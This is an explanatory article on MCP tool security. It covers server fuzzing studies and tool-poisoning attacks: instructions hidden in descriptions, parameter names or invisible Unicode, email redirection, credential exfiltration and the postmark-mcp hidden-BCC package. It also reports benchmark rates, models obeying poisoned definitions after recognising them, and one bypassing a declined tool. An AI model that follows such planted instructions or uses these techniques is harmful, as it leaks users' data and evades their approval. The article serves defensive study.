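Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 working servers in July 2026. The testing software, Corvus, could examine 414 of them. It inspected their definitions, sent test values and malformed messages, and looked for signs of faults, such as unusual delays or revealing errors. Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and filed 68 security advisories. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the rest were being kept confidential while developers had time to fix the faults.

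In one public case, a document-search server inserted the caller's search text directly into a database query. A test value produced a much larger response than a normal search, which showed that the value had changed the query. The developer has since released a fix.

Corvus also flagged 31 servers, about 7 per cent of those tested, for accepting input that should have failed schema validation. This is the closest figure in the three studies to a count of servers that don't enforce their schemas. It is an estimate, because Padilla hasn't measured how often each of Corvus's tests is wrong.

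The paper reports that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8 per cent, had no OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. It later calls these servers unauthenticated, which is too strong because some used fixed tokens or API keys. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all found 106 among 464, or 23 per cent. The sample also over-represents open servers, because it leaves out those that refused every test request.

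Some of the indirect evidence has other possible explanations. In one advisory, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch an internal cloud address, but 0.3 seconds in the control test. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the cloud provider's credential service. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection attempt that timed out could cause the same delay. The developer's fix was sound in either case because it restricted the tool to approved domains.

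A single researcher did all the work. Others would find it hard to repeat the tests on the same servers, because 193 of the 464 servers in the third scan had disappeared three days later. The study also doesn't cover servers that run locally on users' machines.

### The 253 faults in 118 servers

Ananto and colleagues used each tool's description to infer which inputs it should reject. A schema might declare both a web address and a file path as text, but the descriptions show that they need different checks. Their software, ToFu, has a language model choose checks for each tool and write initial test values. ToFu then varies those values automatically for 60 seconds per tool, which is called fuzzing. It can record which files, programs and network addresses the code uses in Python servers, but in JavaScript servers it mostly has to infer a fault when a tool accepts a bad value.

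One tool in the study takes screenshots of web pages. Its schema requires a valid URL, and its description refers to the target as a webpage. The tool also accepted URLs of files on the server's disk and returned screenshots of their contents. Every such call satisfied the schema and ended without an error. The fix is to accept only `http` and `https` URLs and to refuse those that lead to the server or its private network.

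The software reported 508 possible faults. After manual review, the researchers discarded 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates, which left 253:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Output that repeats dangerous text unescaped | 115 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| False log entries | 58 |
| Requests to forbidden network addresses | 7 |
| Disclosure of data | 5 |
| Execution of operating-system commands | 3 |
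| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

Unescaped output and false log entries make up 68 per cent of the 253 vulnerabilities, and their seriousness depends on how the text is used. Text that a browser would run as code does nothing in a plain-text log. The 64 file-access faults are a greater concern, since an attacker may be able to read or overwrite data directly. Divya (2026) puts the total in the headline of a news article, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, but also notes that the study didn't confirm exploitation of every affected deployment.

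The 118 faulty servers are 43 per cent of the 273 in the sample, but that percentage doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. The researchers began with 13,875 records in a public collection and removed unpopular projects, projects in other languages and servers that wouldn't install. They then kept only servers on which at least one tool had accepted a hostile test value and returned successfully. This excluded servers that needed an account with an outside service, and it would have excluded a server that correctly refused every hostile value.

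The software misses some faults too. Three identical runs each produced 427 to 436 unreviewed reports, but only 342 appeared in all three. Longer tests on 34 servers contributed 22 of the 253 confirmed faults. Switching on every check for every tool revealed another 13 real faults, along with many false alarms.

Developers can test their own servers the same way, with values that the description rules out as well as values that the schema rules out. They should do so in an isolated environment, because during the study one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a third started new processes without limit.

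## How can text in a tool definition make a model leak data?

While the faulty servers in those studies put their own files and databases at risk by accepting bad input, a malicious server can put its users' data at risk. The model reads the server's tool definitions, so the server's operator can use them to influence the model before the server runs any calls.

Sometimes the data is already in the conversation, such as a customer's email that a support worker pasted in, and the model sends it as an argument in a call that looks ordinary. In other cases, the model first fetches the data with another tool, such as a file reader, and then passes it on.

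### Why a model acts on a definition

In *MCP*, a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes getting Claude Desktop to print the part of its system prompt that listed its tools. That part included the titles, descriptions and parameter names that the tools' servers had supplied.

The model has no reliable way to separate documentation from commands, because honest definitions also contain commands, which may cover when to use a tool or which tool to call first. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers. It flagged nine as suspicious, six of them only for mentioning another tool on the same server, such as one to use instead.

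When the model writes a call, it needs a value for every required field and often fills in optional ones too. It chooses values that fit each field's name, type and description, and it can draw on anything in its context. A field called `order_id` leads it to look for an order number, and a field called `conversation_history` can lead it to copy out the conversation. JSON Schema has no keyword that limits a value to what the task needs.

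Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven agent frameworks, the software between the server and the model, and found that all of them, including LangChain and CrewAI, pass tool descriptions to the model without checking the content. When the researchers reported problems of this kind, LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft, which maintains AutoGen, and deepset, which maintains Haystack, replied that they treat MCP servers as trusted. Checking the definitions is therefore left to whoever installs the server.

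Tool-calling interfaces other than MCP have the same weakness. Rehberger also controlled one of ChatGPT's replies through the description in an OpenAPI file.

### A free-text field on the refund tool

Suppose the shop stops running its own payments server and connects the support desk to one from an outside company. The company's `refund_order` tool takes the same three arguments, but its schema describes `reason` like this:

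```json
"reason": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Why the customer wants a refund, with any background that may help our reviewers."
}
```

The customer's email mentions that the mug was a present for her sister, who is in hospital, and gives a phone number. An earlier lookup has added a note that the customer disputed two card payments last year. The model might write only "Mug arrived broken", or it might add the sister, the phone number and the disputes, since all of them could count as useful background. The call would pass validation, the refund would go through, and the company would have personal data it didn't need.

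This description doesn't tell the model to hide what it sends, and an honest company could easily have written it. The support worker can catch the problem only if the approval dialog shows the whole value and she reads it.

An honest company can limit what the `reason` field carries. If the field accepts only "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other", each call reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits through it. A limit of 200 characters would help much less, because a name, a phone number and a diagnosis fit easily. A dishonest company won't restrict its own schema, and `order_id` in this schema also accepts any text.

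### Parameter names as requests

A suggestive parameter name can be enough to make a model leak data, even if the parameter has no description. Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, tested this for the AI security company HiddenLayer, using Claude Desktop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool added two numbers, and its description covered only that. Pearcy gave it extra parameters unrelated to addition.

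The model sent the conversation so far when a parameter was named `conversation_history`, and the host's standing instructions when it was named `system_prompt`. Other names led it to send a list of the tools on every connected server, and the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to those tools. This material seems to be real, because the system prompt closely resembled copies already public, and the reasoning the model sent was very similar to the reasoning the application displayed.

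Pearcy notes that the responses varied and that the method took perseverance, but doesn't say how many attempts it took. The test therefore shows that such a leak was possible in May 2025, but not how often it would have happened.

Pearcy recommends that hosts refuse to run tools with unused parameters. A host can't apply this rule to tools on a remote server, because it can't see the function body. The server receives each parameter's value even if the function never uses it.

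Two weeks later, Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tried other parts of the schema for the security company CyberArk. Kosman altered the official Python library's `from_function` routine, which builds the tool definition, so that it added instructions in unusual places. He then connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent:

| Where Kosman put the instruction | Result in Cursor |
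|---|---|
| The type of an argument | Cursor rejected the schema |
| The list of required arguments | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the call |
| An invented keyword in the schema | The model complied |
| The name of an argument | The model complied |

In the last test, the description was harmless, and the argument's name identified the secret file its value should come from. Cursor's two rejections concerned the format of the schema or the call. Validators ignore unknown keywords, so a format check would normally accept an invented one, whatever text it contains.

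Kosman also tested a calculator with a clean definition. Its server returned an error message with a request for the user's private key, supposedly needed to do the sum. The model fetched the key with a file-reading tool and called the calculator again. Inspecting the definition would not have revealed this request.

### Instructions that affect other tools

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which the security company published on 1 April that year. Its researchers gave Cursor a tool that adds two numbers and has a spare text argument called `sidenote`. The description told the model to read two files of credentials, put their contents in `sidenote`, and talk to the user about arithmetic in the meantime. The model did all of this. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full argument even when expanded.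 (Huang and colleagues, whose test of approval dialogs appears earlier, used the same argument name.)

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the addition tool. This time, the addition tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked for an email to somebody else, the agent sent it to the attacker's address without calling the addition tool. A log of the calls would have shown only the trusted email tool, with the wrong recipient among its arguments.

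MCP's separation of servers doesn't prevent this, because the model reads the definitions from all of them and can carry data from one to another. Suppose the support desk also uses a parcel-tracking server whose description lists details of the customer's latest refund as required for each lookup. The model could get those details from the shop's payments server and pass them to the parcel company. The payments server would receive a normal request from an authorised worker, so the payments team would have no sign of a leak.

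*Jumping the line*, by another security company, Trail of Bits, calls the weakness "line jumping" because the definition affects the model before the user has approved any call. The company's researchers wrote a tool description that falsely said the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix made the user's home directory readable and writable by anyone on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications they tested followed the instruction while using other tools.

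A user may approve such a command without understanding it. Trail of Bits points out that people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so an unfamiliar prefix may not look suspicious. Refusing the tool may not help either. In one of Pearcy's tests, the description included an instruction to create a file if the user declined the tool. When the user declined, the model created the file through a different server without another request for permission.

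These demonstrations all date from spring 2025 and come from companies that sell security products or services. The companies published attacks that worked, which is reasonable evidence that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The applications and models have changed since then.

### Characters that people can't see

An attacker can also write instructions in a tool description using characters that most software doesn't display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a block of "tag" characters that once served to mark the language of a text. Each basic Latin letter has a counterpart in this block, whose number is higher by E0000 in hexadecimal. For example, the letter "e" is U+0065, and its invisible counterpart is U+E0065. The model still receives these characters and may understand them.

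Rehberger hid an instruction in invisible text in the description of a tool that returns a message of the day. When he inspected the tool in Claude Desktop, the description looked normal. When he asked for the message, Claude first called a different tool, as the hidden text instructed. Claude Desktop requested permission for each call, so an attentive user could have noticed the unexpected tool. Rehberger says that he had reported more than a year earlier that Claude follows invisible text, and that Anthropic had not considered it a security vulnerability.

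Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, sent eight kinds of malicious text through real MCP connections. All eight arrived in the data that a host would normally give to its model. Only the text in tag characters was missing from the approval view, which Rashidi built as a program that strips out invisible characters. The experiment shows that MCP delivers hidden text intact, but it doesn't test how current applications display that text. It also doesn't test whether current models obey the text, because Rashidi didn't run a language model.

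Another of Rashidi's eight techniques resembles the refund tool's `reason` field. It placed a request for the whole conversation, including any access keys, in a parameter description. Anyone reading the description could see the request, but a keyword filter missed it because it was worded as documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested hidden characters on models in July 2026, and the attack failed in all 209 valid runs. This is encouraging, but they seem to have tried only one hidden message, since one message across their 12 configurations and 18 models would give 216 runs before exclusions. They also describe the characters as zero-width or bidirectional, which are different from the tag characters that Rehberger used.

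### What tests on 2025 models measured

The best-known measurement is *MCPTox*, a benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025). They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and added their own poisoned tools, which they wrote with the help of language models and checked by hand. Using real servers made the test realistic, but the study isn't evidence that anyone had poisoned them.

In each test case, the model received the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request from a user. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the poisoned description asked. The researchers wrote three kinds of attack:

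| Attack | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request matches the poisoned tool, whose description diverts the model to another tool | 224 | 36.7% |
| The user requests something else, and the description adds an unrelated call | 548 | 26.7% |
| The user requests something else, and the description changes an argument of the correct call | 725 | 46.7% |

The most successful attack resembles Invariant Labs' email experiment. The model calls the tool that the user wanted, with only one wrong value. This may make the attack harder for a model to recognise, and probably for a person too.

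The cases in the table add up to 1,497, although the paper's abstract gives 1,348. The average success rate was 36.5 per cent across 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with reasoning on or off. Rates ranged from 5.1 per cent for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. They exclude invalid responses and are based on the calls that models wrote, without confirmation that any data reached an attacker.

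Wang and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on its wording. They moved instructions from an older benchmark, which hides them in tool results, into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time on one setting of Qwen3-8b and never on another, compared with 41.8 and 14.0 per cent for the team's own attacks. They suggest that an instruction in a description needs to specify when it applies, and that the older attacks specified only what to do. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack was badly written.

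Attackers can also improve the wording automatically. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for implicit tool poisoning, in which the model never calls the poisoned tool but misuses a legitimate one because of the poisoned tool's description. The program starts with a description that resembles an honest tool's. One language model writes five versions of the malicious part, a second checks whether each version looks suspicious, and a third tests how an agent would respond to it. The program keeps the best version and tries again, normally for up to three rounds.

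Li and colleagues tested the new descriptions on the 548 cases in the table's second row, with 12 model settings. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate rose from 48.2 per cent with the handwritten attacks to 84.2 per cent with the new descriptions. On DeepSeek-R1, it rose only slightly, from 66.0 to 66.7 per cent. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, a malicious-tool detector flagged only 0.3 per cent of the new descriptions.

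The 84.2 per cent figure needs caution because GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model and its starting rate of 48.2 per cent doesn't fit the earlier study. In MCPTox, at most 6.8 per cent of attacks of this kind succeeded against the same model, while the other models' rates are roughly similar in the two papers. The general finding is more secure, because the automatic method did better than the handwritten attacks on most of the models.

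The rates for 2025 models are now mainly of historical interest. The conference version of *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026 with the same headline figures, which makes the results look more recent than they are. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer model with the version listed on the *MCPTox* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations. That version uses a language model to judge success, so its scores may not be directly comparable with the originals.

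### Results from July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest of these tests on 2026 models between 22 and 24 July. They connected each agent to an honest server, which could read files and send web requests, and to a malicious one with poisoned definitions. They planted a secret in a file in the agent's workspace, then set up a web server as the attacker's collection point and recorded whatever arrived there. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 configurations, which were 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's interface without a framework.

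Of 9,215 valid runs, 2,113 ended in a successful attack, or 22.9 per cent. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
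| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The framework usually mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. A second run of the whole experiment gave almost the same total.

Runs counted as "successful" had several outcomes. In 255 of them, or 2.8 per cent of all valid runs, the planted secret reached the collection point. In another 487, the agent contacted the collection point without sending the secret. The remaining 1,371 mostly involved calls to dummy tools on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would receive whatever those calls contained, so 2.8 per cent underestimates how often data would escape. The 22.9 per cent success rate is too high an estimate because it includes 290 runs in which the agent read the planted file but didn't send it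 anywhere.

The names of the attacks can also mislead. For example, the results for "streaming injection" come from a test that didn't use streaming and only mentioned it in a tool description. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related problem in MCP security research, in which the label given to an experimental treatment partly determines the reported outcome. Other researchers may reproduce such a result exactly and still learn little about the attack.

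The "parameter binding" attack class had the highest rate, at 51.9 per cent. That fits the demonstrations with argument names and values, but judging by the 208 valid runs, this class again appears to have been tested with a single attack. A different attack of the same class might have done much better or worse.

Results can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9 per cent, but one of the least vulnerable in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, at 3.6 per cent. The two studies used different attacks, different software and perhaps different versions of the model. R1 might also have looked safe in the second test because it made few usable tool calls of any kind. Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule this out, because they didn't measure how well the models did the same tasks without an attack.

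Their agents each handled one user request, so the results may not apply to long conversations. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such conversations, with real servers, tasks over several turns and 20 types of attack.

### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their clearest evidence comes from testing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes they tested. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with their automatically written attacks. For example, the success rate against Qwen3-8b was 7.4 per cent without reasoning and 40.5 per cent with it.

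The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for Qwen3 did not rise steadily with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 41.8, 27.1, 58.5 and 50.6 per cent. Some small models may also have resisted only because they failed to connect the poisoned description with the user's request. In MCPTox, models that resisted an attack had most often ignored the instruction, and every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

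Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern in the July 2026 results. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were all below 2 per cent, while the older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were at 14.5 and 12.5 per cent. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of its 530 valid runs (42 per cent), so it seems to have recognised many of the attacks rather than failed to understand them.

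In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as an attack and then made the harmful call anyway.

Mistral's models show the opposite trend from Anthropic's. Mistral Large 3 was more vulnerable than both its predecessor, Large 2, and the much smaller Ministral 3. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a company's investment in safety training probably matters more than a model's size or age. This is plausible, but they didn't measure that investment. They also took their attacks from published techniques, so some models may have learned to recognise those attacks during training.

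The two sets of results are compatible. Greater capability helps a model understand an attack's instructions and complete the several steps required, but whether it goes ahead also depends on how its developer trained it to treat instructions from tools. A capable model without that training could therefore be the easiest to exploit. The low rates for the newest Claude models come from fixed attacks, and an attacker who kept adjusting the wording, as Li and colleagues' program does, might succeed more often.

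### How often do attackers do this?

Every rate above applies only once the user has connected a malicious server, so a 22.9 per cent success rate doesn't mean that 22.9 per cent of MCP users, servers or calls are affected. The risk to an ordinary user also depends on how likely that connection is, which none of these tests measured. An attacker would have to persuade someone to install the server, or change the tool definitions on a server that people already use.

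Rashidi collected five published vulnerabilities in MCP software, including one in which injected instructions could make a server from the software company Kong send unintended requests. The list shows that real products had weaknesses attackers could use, but not how many attackers used them.

Scanning public registries for suspicious descriptions would be a poor way to measure how common poisoning is if it is rare, because false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught 20 of their 45 attacks, or 44 per cent, and wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of the harmless descriptions. At those rates, in a registry of 10,000 tools with ten poisoned, it would flag about four of the poisoned tools and 719 harmless ones. If none were poisoned, it would flag 720. Someone would have to read every flagged description to find the real attacks, and would still miss more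 than half of them.

Reading the descriptions wouldn't always reveal a company's intent either. The `reason` field on the outside company's refund tool collects more than a refund requires, and the company would word the field's description the same way whether it wanted to help its reviewers or gather customers' data.

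## How can a client tell whether a tool does what it says?

Suppose the shop's developers want to know whether the outside company's `refund_order` tool only issues refunds. They can read the tool's definition, but it can mislead them in three ways. The code may never have matched the definition. The company may rewrite the definition after the shop approves the tool. Or the company may change the code but not the definition, so the shop sees the same name, description and schema while the tool does something different.

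Security researchers call a malicious change to a tool after its approval a "rug pull". According to *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for studying attacks on MCP, Invariant Labs described it first. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, uses the term for any malicious change to an approved tool's functions, data access or permissions, whether or not the definition changes. A client receives every new definition but may never receive the code, so it may not be able to detect a change made only in the code.

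### The line added to postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email-delivery service, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that another developer had copied this code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Line 231 of version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every outgoing email to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the same developer.

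Koi wrote "Nothing else changes" in its timeline for that version, so the tool definitions presumably stayed the same. A model would have written the same recipient, subject and text as before, and an approval dialog would have shown them correctly. The intended recipients couldn't see the extra address either.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the npm upload to 15 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September, and Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's report to 25 September. The malicious version was therefore available for about eight days before anyone published a warning. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before such a change, but these dates put the change two days after the upload.

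The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643, so the weekly figure can't describe a long period of steady use. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, which it calls a guess. It assumed that 20 per cent of the weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. A download may also be an automated copy or a repeat installation by the same person.

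The evidence for the malicious code itself is stronger. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public database entry based on a report from Google's open-source security team, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Koi says the developer deleted the package from npm after its researchers contacted him. Copies already installed would have kept working and adding the hidden recipient.

### How often do descriptions and code disagree?

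Descriptions can also be wrong by mistake. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of mismatch in 2,214 Python servers with 19,200 tools.

For each tool, the DCIChecker software collected the main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels down), and sensitive operations such as network requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared this code with the tool's name, schema and description under two prompts, one asking whether they were consistent and the other whether they were inconsistent. When the two answers differed, the model was given a third prompt to weigh the reasons and decide. The wording made a large difference. On real tools labelled by hand, the model found only 47 per cent of the mismatches with the first prompt alone. With the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth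 of its alerts were false.

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 (11.2 per cent) of the remaining 17,030, and 775 servers (35 per cent) had at least one flagged tool.

The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, and reported that DCIChecker finds 97.5 per cent of mismatches. That figure is probably too high for the full collection, where unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by eight to one. If 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 unflagged tools are also mismatched, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and found about 83 per cent. The share of mismatched tools would then be nearer 13 per cent than 11, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five misses.

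Most of the mismatches don't involve hidden behaviour. The largest group, 35.4 per cent, consists of tools whose descriptions promise something the code doesn't do. Undeclared side effects account for 24.8 per cent, which is about 470 tools, or 2.8 per cent of those checked. Some of these could do serious harm. One tool's description promised to convert a PDF file locally, but the code uploaded the file to an outside service. An "echo" tool returned the user's message with a secret key from the server's environment attached. Another tool, which submits orders to a currency exchange, promised to ask for the user's approval first and never did. (Shi and colleagues classify that one mainly as a false promise, so the 2.8 per cent doesn't capture every dangerous mismatch.)

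A larger study from a few months earlier, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the MCP-ITP team), examined 10,240 servers with software called MCPDiFF. A language model summarised the functions in each server's code and the features in its README and manifest files, and the software measured how closely the summaries agreed. In 1,393 servers, or 13.6 per cent, less than 80 per cent of the functionality matched.

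This figure looks similar to Shi and colleagues' 11.2 per cent, but it counts servers instead of tools. It also concerns the text a person might read before installing a server, which can differ from the definitions a model receives. For example, the documentation for longport-mcp, a stock-trading server, left out its functions for submitting and cancelling orders, but a client can still see those functions if the server lists them as tools. MCPDiFF also does not cover features that are described but missing from the code, which were the most common fault in Shi and colleagues' study.

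### Which checks help with which problem

None of the usual remedies covers all three problems:

| Remedy | Code that never matched | Changed definition | Changed code, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour hints | No | No | No |
| Stored hash of the definition | No | Yes | No |
| Signed definition | No | Only changes by someone other than the signer | No |
| Pinned package and dependencies | No | On a local server | On a local server, except for code it loads while running |
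| Source scan | Often | If someone repeats it | If someone repeats it for every version |
| Registry review | Only if reviewers examine the code | Only after another review | Only after another review of the code |
| Sandboxed observation | If the tests trigger the behaviour | No, though it can show a related change in behaviour | If someone repeats the tests and they trigger the change |

Behaviour hints are the weakest evidence because the server's developer writes them. A developer can set `readOnlyHint` to true to indicate that a tool doesn't change anything, but the protocol doesn't check this against the code, so the specification treats hints as untrusted by default. Even accurate hints wouldn't have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because a tool that sends email changes things and contacts the outside world whether or not it adds an extra recipient.

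Many tools have no safety hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a list of 24,135 and tried to start them. Fewer than half completed the opening exchange of messages. In this random draw, 58.8 per cent of tools had no safety hints, compared with 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked set of servers, so studies of well-known servers probably make hints look more common than they are.

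If a developer marks a tool as destructive, the host still has a good reason to ask the user before running it, though a hint that a tool is harmless isn't a good reason to skip asking. Hints also help people with access to the code, who can easily spot a mismatch such as a tool marked read-only that deletes records.

### Comparing definitions with a stored hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint has 64 hexadecimal digits, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. A host can compute a fingerprint when the user approves a tool and compare it with a new one each time it fetches the definition:

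```python
def fingerprint(tool: dict) -> str:
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

The function sorts the field names first because the same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order. If the shop stored a fingerprint of the refund company's tool, later changes would have these effects:

| Change | Fingerprint | Consequence for the shop |
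|---|---|---|
| The schema's description of `reason` now requests the customer's recent messages | Different | The host can stop the tool until someone reviews it |
| The description gains invisible characters | Different | The same, even though the text looks unchanged |
| A library upgrade adds or removes `title` labels | Different | A false alarm |
| The server starts to send a copy of each refund to an advertiser | Same | No warning |
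| The server sent those copies before the shop approved it | Same | No warning |

The host has to fingerprint the tool's whole definition. A fingerprint of the main description alone wouldn't reveal the new request under `reason`, which is in the schema.

A client that compares fingerprints of a tool's description also has to prepare the text in exactly the same way each time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a program that removed surrounding spaces from server descriptions before computing their fingerprints. A later check left the spaces in and wrongly reported that 34 of 781 descriptions had changed.

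When the fingerprints differ, the host should withhold the tool and show the user the old and new text side by side. The user can't decide what to do from a message that only reports a change. In 2025, *ETDI* described clients that typically neither withheld the tool nor showed the change, because they didn't fetch and verify the full definition again after the user approved the tool.

Some software had the same weakness in its configuration. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes an attack on Cursor that Check Point researchers demonstrated. The attacker created a harmless file, waited for the user to approve it, and then added a malicious command. Cursor didn't request approval again.

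### When does the client notice a change?

A client can compare only the definitions it has fetched, and it may reuse a saved copy for some time. Under the current revision of Model Context Protocol, each tool list must include a `ttlMs` value, a hint about how many milliseconds the copy stays fresh. Suppose the refund company sets it to 300,000, or five minutes. The client fetches the list at 10:00, and the company rewrites a description at 10:01. A client that waits the full five minutes won't see the new text before 10:05, and it may see it much later if it fetches the list only when a user needs a tool.

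Change notices can help a client detect changes to the tool list sooner. The client receives them only if it opens a long-lived request called `subscriptions/listen` and asks for `toolsListChanged` notices. When one arrives, the client still has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

Both mechanisms rely on the server. A dishonest operator can change a definition without sending a notice, and can set `ttlMs` to 86,400,000 so that clients keep their copies for a day. The value is only a hint, so a cautious host can fetch the list sooner, such as before a large refund.

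For poisoned descriptions, the delay is less dangerous than it may seem, because the model reads the host's copy. New instructions can't reach the model until the host fetches them, and the host can compare fingerprints then. The host should check the same copy it will give the model, because a hostile server could return a clean list to one request and a poisoned list to the next.

The current revision also recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time. This helps a host that computes one fingerprint for the whole list, because reordering the tools would change the fingerprint even if the tools themselves were the same. A separate fingerprint for each tool avoids this problem and shows which tool has changed.

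Fetching the tool list more often does not help a client detect changes to a tool's code. A client that fetched the `postmark-mcp` tool list every second would presumably have received the same definitions before and after the update to 1.0.16.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A publisher signs a file by using a private key to compute a short code from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's owner signed exactly this file. If the refund company signed its tool definitions, an attacker who took over a gateway between the company and the shop couldn't alter them unnoticed. But the company could later sign a worse definition, so the shop would still need its stored fingerprint to detect the change.

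The impostor who published `postmark-mcp` would also have signed it, so a signature would have protected only users who checked whether the signer was Postmark. Those users would have rejected every version, including the harmless ones.

Pinning works better against an update like 1.0.16. A team that runs a local server records the exact version it has reviewed, along with a hash of the package file, and its software refuses to install anything else. If Koi is right about the earlier versions, a team that had pinned `postmark-mcp` to 1.0.15 would have kept its email private. A team that had configured its software to use the latest version would have automatically installed the one with the hidden recipient. But pinning delays security fixes, so the team has to review new versions regularly. Reviews can be quick, since the dangerous difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 was a single line.

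A tool's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that load part of their code from elsewhere while running, so they can behave differently without a package update. In *ProbeID* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent the same test inputs to 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. They found that 7 of 59 tools had changed their responses, although the recorded versions had stayed the same.

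There was no sign of malice in any of the seven tools. Three were weather tools that returned new data. A fourth, which recommends Amazon documentation, gradually changed all its answers, presumably because the service behind it had changed. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers. The servers' MCP library accepted a wide range of versions of its validation library, and the reinstallation brought in a version with different error messages. A team can prevent this last kind of change by pinning the server and every dependency.

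### Scanning the source

Scanners read code without running it. Shi and colleagues compared their software with five others on 197 mismatched tools from real servers and 280 mismatches that they had created for the test:

| Software | Purpose | Real mismatches flagged (of 197) | Artificial mismatches flagged (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Comparing descriptions with code | 192 | 263 |
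| MCPDiFF, as rebuilt by Shi and colleagues | Comparing descriptions with code | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | Risks in agents and MCP servers | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Security faults in Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
| Semgrep | Security faults in many languages | 5 | 12 |

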